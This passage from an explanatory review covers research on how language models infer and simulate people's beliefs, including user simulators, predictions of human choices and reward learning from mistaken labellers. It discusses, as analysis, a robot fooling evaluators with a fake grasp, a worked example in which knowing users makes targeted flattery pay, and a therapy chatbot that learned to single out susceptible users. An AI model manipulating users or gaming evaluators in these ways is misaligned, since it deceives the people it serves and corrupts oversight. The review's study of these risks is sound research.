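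Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *DialToM*, found a similar gap between identifying a speaker's mental state and using it to predict what comes next. They tested 14 language models on real conversations from counselling, emotional support and fundraising, and most correctly identified what a speaker believed, wanted or felt at least 80% of the time. The researchers then withheld the conversation, gave the models only a description of the speaker's mental state, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Most models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, at about 83%, and giving its reasoning to weaker models raised their scores by up to 76 points. The test probably exaggerates the practical problem, because an assistant normally has the conversation, and scores rose as the researchers restored it. Gemini's result also suggests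 that the failure is not inherent to language models.

### Keeping a record of what someone has seen

A model that reads Nina's story knows where the passport is, and a common mistake is to answer from that knowledge instead of hers. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, call this perspective leakage. Their method prevents it by keeping a separate record for each person in the story. At each step t,

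O_t = Ω(E_t), B_t = Γ(B_{t−1}, O_t), A_t = π(G, B_t).

Here E_t is the true situation, O_t the part of it that the person can observe, B_t their belief, G their goal and A_t their action, which then changes the situation. Fixed rules allow a person's beliefs to change only in response to events they saw or heard about. When the brother moves the passport, E_t changes but Nina's O_t doesn't, so B_t still places the passport in the drawer. The method then rejects every answer that conflicts with the record. It can also track nested beliefs, such as what Nina thinks her brother believes.

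In effect, this method runs the human model from the first section forwards, from goals, observations and beliefs to behaviour. With Claude Opus, it reached an average accuracy of 95.94% across five benchmarks. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 73% to 96%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-14B from 46% to 95%. When the researchers only prompted GPT-5.4 to organize its own reasoning under the same headings, it scored 78%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from making the model follow the record, rather than from prompting it to consider beliefs.

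However, these stories include information that ordinary conversations leave out, such as who was in the room when something moved. A traveller who plans to take the 8:50 train doesn't list the airline notices they have read. If the record contains a wrong guess about what someone has seen, the rules will derive a wrong belief from it.

### A simulated user with a visible mind

Recorded conversations don't reveal what users were thinking, so they contain few examples of assistance from someone who knew. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, solve this by inventing the users:

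1. A language model receives a persona and a situation, and writes down the user's mental state. This includes unresolved goals, values, trust in the assistant, mood and current concerns.
2. It writes the user's next message on the basis of that state.
3. An assistant called the Oracle reads the same state together with the conversation, and replies.
4. The simulator updates the state in light of the reply, and the cycle repeats.
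5. A second model, the student, learns to reproduce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone. It never sees the state, either in training or in use.

The student learns by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it would end up with

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(state | conversation) × P(Oracle's reply | conversation, state),

summed over the possible states. It therefore picks up whatever clues the conversation contains about the state, and where there are none it mixes the Oracle's replies in proportion to how common each state is.

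A drawback of this mixing is that the student may not learn to ask what the user wants, because an Oracle that already knows has little reason to demonstrate asking. In the earlier example, a user who writes "Shorten this report" has a 70% chance of wanting a summary instead of tighter wording. The Oracle knows which one the user wants and does it. The student would then write a summary 70% of the time and tighten the wording otherwise, for an average return of 0.16, whereas asking would return 0.9. The drivers who had heard the weather forecast posed the same problem for imitation learning. None of the benchmarks in the study measures whether the student asks when it should.

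Wang and colleagues trained three models on 8,244 examples, which combined the Oracle's replies with questions and answers about the simulated users. The gains were large on what the benchmarks do measure. PrefEval tests whether a model's replies respect a preference the user expressed earlier. The BigToM scores use the strict pairwise method.

| Model | Following preferences (PrefEval) | Inferring beliefs (BigToM) | Predicting actions (BigToM) |
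|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4% → 56.8% (+33.4) | 31.0% → 44.0% | 23.5% → 31.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% → 65.4% (+40.9) | 18.5% → 43.3% | 39.5% → 57.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 52.5% → 79.1% (+26.6) | 30.2% → 22.0% | 59.2% → 52.2% |

OLMo became much better at following preferences and worse at both BigToM tasks, although it improved slightly on another theory-of-mind test. The experiments don't explain why. In a further test with Llama, the two abilities responded to different training. Training Llama only on questions and answers about simulated users raised its average theory-of-mind score from 40.5% to 52.3% but slightly lowered its preference score, to 22.7%. Training it only on the Oracle's replies raised the preference score to 66.0% and the theory-of-mind average to just 46.3%. The amount of data also differed between these conditions, so the comparison is rough.

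The larger uncertainty is whether the simulated states match those of real users. Wang and colleagues describe the states as variables that the simulator defines, not measurements of anyone's mind. GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the Oracle, so the link between a belief and the message it leads to comes from that model's predictions of how people behave. Human reviewers passed 98% of a sample of 1,240 conversations, which shows that the conversations were coherent and matched the invented states, but not that real users have such states. The main experiments also don't include a student trained on replies from an assistant without access to the states, so they don't show how much that access contributed. GPT-5-mini scored 90.8% on the preference test without this training, so stronger models may have less to gain.

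### Simulators trained on real users

Researchers can also train a model on records of real users instead of inventing users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM, on the users' side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT. It learned to write the user's next message or end the conversation, given the conversation so far and a short summary of what the user wanted.

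Until then, researchers had mostly simulated users by asking a chatbot to play one. Chatbots do this poorly, and the better they are as assistants, the worse they are at simulating users. Their training rewards clear and complete answers, while real users make little effort, reveal what they want bit by bit, and leave without saying goodbye. GPT-4o as the assistant completed 74.6% of coding and mathematics tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, though a simulator that garbled some of the requirements would also lower the score.

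Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chatbots in assistance games with simulated users whose goals are hidden. If those users explain everything in their first message, the assistant has no reason to learn to ask questions.

UserLM learns what users write but not their reasons for writing it, which *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to model as well. Its simulator first describes a person's belief, goal, emotion, value, stance or communication style, such as "disagrees with the policy", and then writes a response. A language model compares each description with what the person actually wrote and scores how well the two match. Reinforcement learning rewards the simulator for good descriptions as well as good final responses. The data came from 26,000 people who had commented on news videos, reviewed books, discussed personal problems on Reddit or written in similar settings.

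Simulators trained only to imitate people's text did worst in the study. They matched the tone but often expressed the opposite opinion. HumanLM outperformed the best alternative by an average of 16.3%, but it scored only about 13 out of 100 for matching the main points of real responses. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since the same person might not write the same comment twice, and nobody knows the highest achievable score. In a separate test, 111 people responded to a Reddit post and then compared their response with three simulated ones. They rated HumanLM's as the most similar 41.4% of the time, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two simulators.

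The descriptions are still guesses. The scoring model can check whether a belief fits a comment, but it has no separate evidence that the commenter held it. The three evaluators in the first section preferred the same robot clip for three different reasons, and a description of any one of those reasons would have fitted all three labels. The descriptions can therefore improve predictions even when they are wrong.

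### How accurately language models predict people

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested models from 2024 on choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10, using a data set of people's answers to thousands of such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with only 0.48 for people's choices. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to people's choices when the researchers asked it about monkeys instead.

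A second test reversed the task and asked GPT-4o to infer what someone liked from what they had picked. Its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those people made, probably because people also assume others are more rational than they really are. The error is hard to spot because a person checking the model's inferences would tend to agree with them. The restaurant experiments by Evans and colleagues had the same weakness.

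These models are now old, and most later tests measure how models themselves choose rather than how well they predict people's choices. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* reports that frontier reasoning models in early 2026 chose between gambles almost rationally, unlike people. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), two of the models followed average payouts much more consistently than people did. But a model that chooses rationally itself may still be able to predict accurately that people won't.

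Broader comparisons suggest that general progress hasn't closed the gap between models and people. *CogGym* (2026) finds across 258 experiments that models agree with people much less than two halves of a group of people agree with each other, although the same models have improved sharply at mathematics and coding. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 54 open models with people on 13 kinds of task. In a memory test, the models falsely recognized the same decoys as people, but also falsely recognized far more ordinary items. Larger models weren't consistently closer to people.

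Training a language model on human choices helps it predict other people's choices. *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, describes a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, the model predicted the choices of new participants better than models that psychologists had designed for that task.

Centaur's critics accept much of this but dispute what it means. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it offers no mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines a task in which some people plan two steps ahead and others repeat whatever paid off last time. Centaur's choices show the same mixture of strategies, but it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in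 *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, test prediction and generation separately. A model that predicts someone's next choice can rely on the person's real choices so far, but one that generates a whole session has to build on its own earlier choices, so its errors can compound as they do in behavioural cloning.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*. They argue that fitting many related experiments, as Centaur does, strengthens the case that a model captures something real about people, but that an explanation also needs tests for which rival theories make different predictions, and comparisons between models that differ in one component. The second version of Nina's story is a small test of this kind.

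*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) gives an example of how far these abilities can diverge. It tests Minitaur, a small model fine-tuned on the same kind of human data as Centaur. In a card-sorting task with four options and a rule that keeps changing, Minitaur predicted people's choices best of seven open models, though only slightly better than guessing. The model that sorted most accurately in the main test predicted people's choices worse than guessing would. But Minitaur answered 65% of questions about false beliefs correctly, while an ordinary Llama model of the same size got 82%. Training on people's choices evidently hadn't made Minitaur good at reasoning about their beliefs.

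The lack of explanation matters for some uses but not others. A reward model already predicts what labellers will prefer, so a better predictor would make a more accurate reward model. But a perfect simulation of the evaluators in the robot hand experiment would approve of the fake grasp as readily as they did. To learn that they wanted a real grasp, the algorithm has to separate what they believed from what they valued.

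### Using a model's features to represent a labeller's beliefs

Lang and Forré propose getting this separation from a language model's internal activity instead of its predictions. Their theory of covering belief models, described earlier, requires a set of features rich enough to express whatever the labeller cares about, and a large network may already contain such a set.

The procedure uses two versions of the network. One reads the full trajectory ξ, and its internal activity is a long list of numbers, φ(ξ). The other reads only the labeller's observation o, and developers adapt it to understand o as the labeller would, which gives φ_person(o). They then look for a list of weights R that reproduces the labeller's scores,

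score(o) ≈ φ_person(o) · R,

and apply the same weights to what really happened:

return(ξ) = φ(ξ) · R.

Nobody has to name the features or write down a belief matrix, but three conditions must hold. First, the concepts that matter to the labeller must be weighted sums of the network's activity. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into parts that people can interpret, provide some evidence for this. Second, as before, labellers must sometimes recognize each kind of flaw. Third, the same weighted sums that extract the truth from φ(ξ) must extract the labeller's beliefs, including mistaken ones, from φ_person(o).

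Lang and Forré call this last condition the most speculative part of their proposal. To see what happens if it fails, suppose the labeller from the earlier example, who scores working code +2 without a visible security hole and −3 with one, misses half of all holes. If φ_person registers only the holes they noticed, the algorithm recovers the true value of a hole, −5. If it registers every hole, code with holes scores +2 half the time and −3 the other half. The average, −0.5, is only 2.5 below the score for code without holes, so the algorithm estimates the value of a hole as −2.5. If the labeller missed every hole, the estimate would be zero, as if they didn't mind holes at all. This is another case of perspective leakage, and the 2024 models' tendency to overestimate people's rationality suggests that it is a real danger.

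Where the log omits the information, the same network can fill both roles. Otherwise, Lang and Forré suggest fine-tuning the network, telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training. Earlier studies found that a model can internally represent a statement as false while asserting it, so an instruction may change what the network writes without changing what it represents. More encouragingly, Centaur's internal activity helped to predict people's brain activity during the same tasks. An early version of the network would know less than the final one, but it would not necessarily overlook the same things as a labeller.

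### The same knowledge can serve manipulation

Someone who knows Nina will look in the drawer can save her a search or choose a hiding place she won't check. Similarly, a system with an accurate model of what a user believes and overlooks can work out which falsehoods they would accept.

A simple calculation shows how a better model of people can make a system behave worse. Suppose false flattery earns 1 point of approval from a user who believes it and loses 3 points with one who sees through it, while an honest answer earns 0. One user in five believes it. A system that can't tell users apart would average

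0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

by flattering everyone, so it stays honest. A system that can identify the believers flatters only them and averages 0.2. Its objective hasn't changed, but its knowledge of users has made dishonesty pay. If the objective instead subtracted 3 points for every user the system misled, whether or not they noticed, flattery would never pay, however well the system knew its users.

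This suggests that the main problem is the objective, and two experiments from earlier sections support that view. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot was given no explicit model of its users, yet training on ratings taught it to single out the 2% who were susceptible. Leaving out the user model therefore doesn't protect users when the conversation contains clues about who is susceptible. Hindsight feedback made Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant serve customers far better without giving it any more information about them.

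A better objective doesn't fully solve the problem. Developers can't penalize misleading someone without knowing what that person believes, so the objective also depends on a model of the person. Other people can also combine a good user model with their own objective. Wang and colleagues list targeted persuasion, dependency and unwanted profiling among the possible harms of systems like theirs. They acknowledge that releasing their work openly helps outsiders audit it but also gives more people access to the capability. They did not test for manipulation. It is also uncertain how much a detailed user model would add, since the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments seemed to come from how much information it gave.

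### Safeguards and privacy

Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys such a system test directly for these harms, have it show how uncertain it is about the user, and let users control what it remembers and how much it personalizes. They call for long-term studies of real users, with informed consent and privacy protections, before anyone draws conclusions about the benefits.

Invented users reduce one privacy risk, because developers don't have to collect private conversations. They can still reflect stereotypes, and Wang and colleagues warn that synthetic data alone doesn't guarantee privacy. Simulators of real people raise harder questions. For most of their data sets, Wu and colleagues had a language model summarize up to 20 of a person's past responses into a profile, which could include the person's likely demographics, interests and writing samples. They removed identifying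 details from the public data, and the participants in their own study agreed to have their writing released. But a profile that can be used to predict someone's reactions could be useful to anyone who works out whose it is. UserLM avoids such profiles by simulating users in general, so it reveals less about any one person but is also less able to represent what that person believes.

Users can control a model of themselves more easily if they can read it. UserHarness produces an explicit record, so an assistant could show the traveller a line such as "believes the airline accepts bags until 9:30" and let them correct it. Whatever the student model in Mind2Dialogue has learned about reading people is spread across its weights, so there is no such line to show the user.
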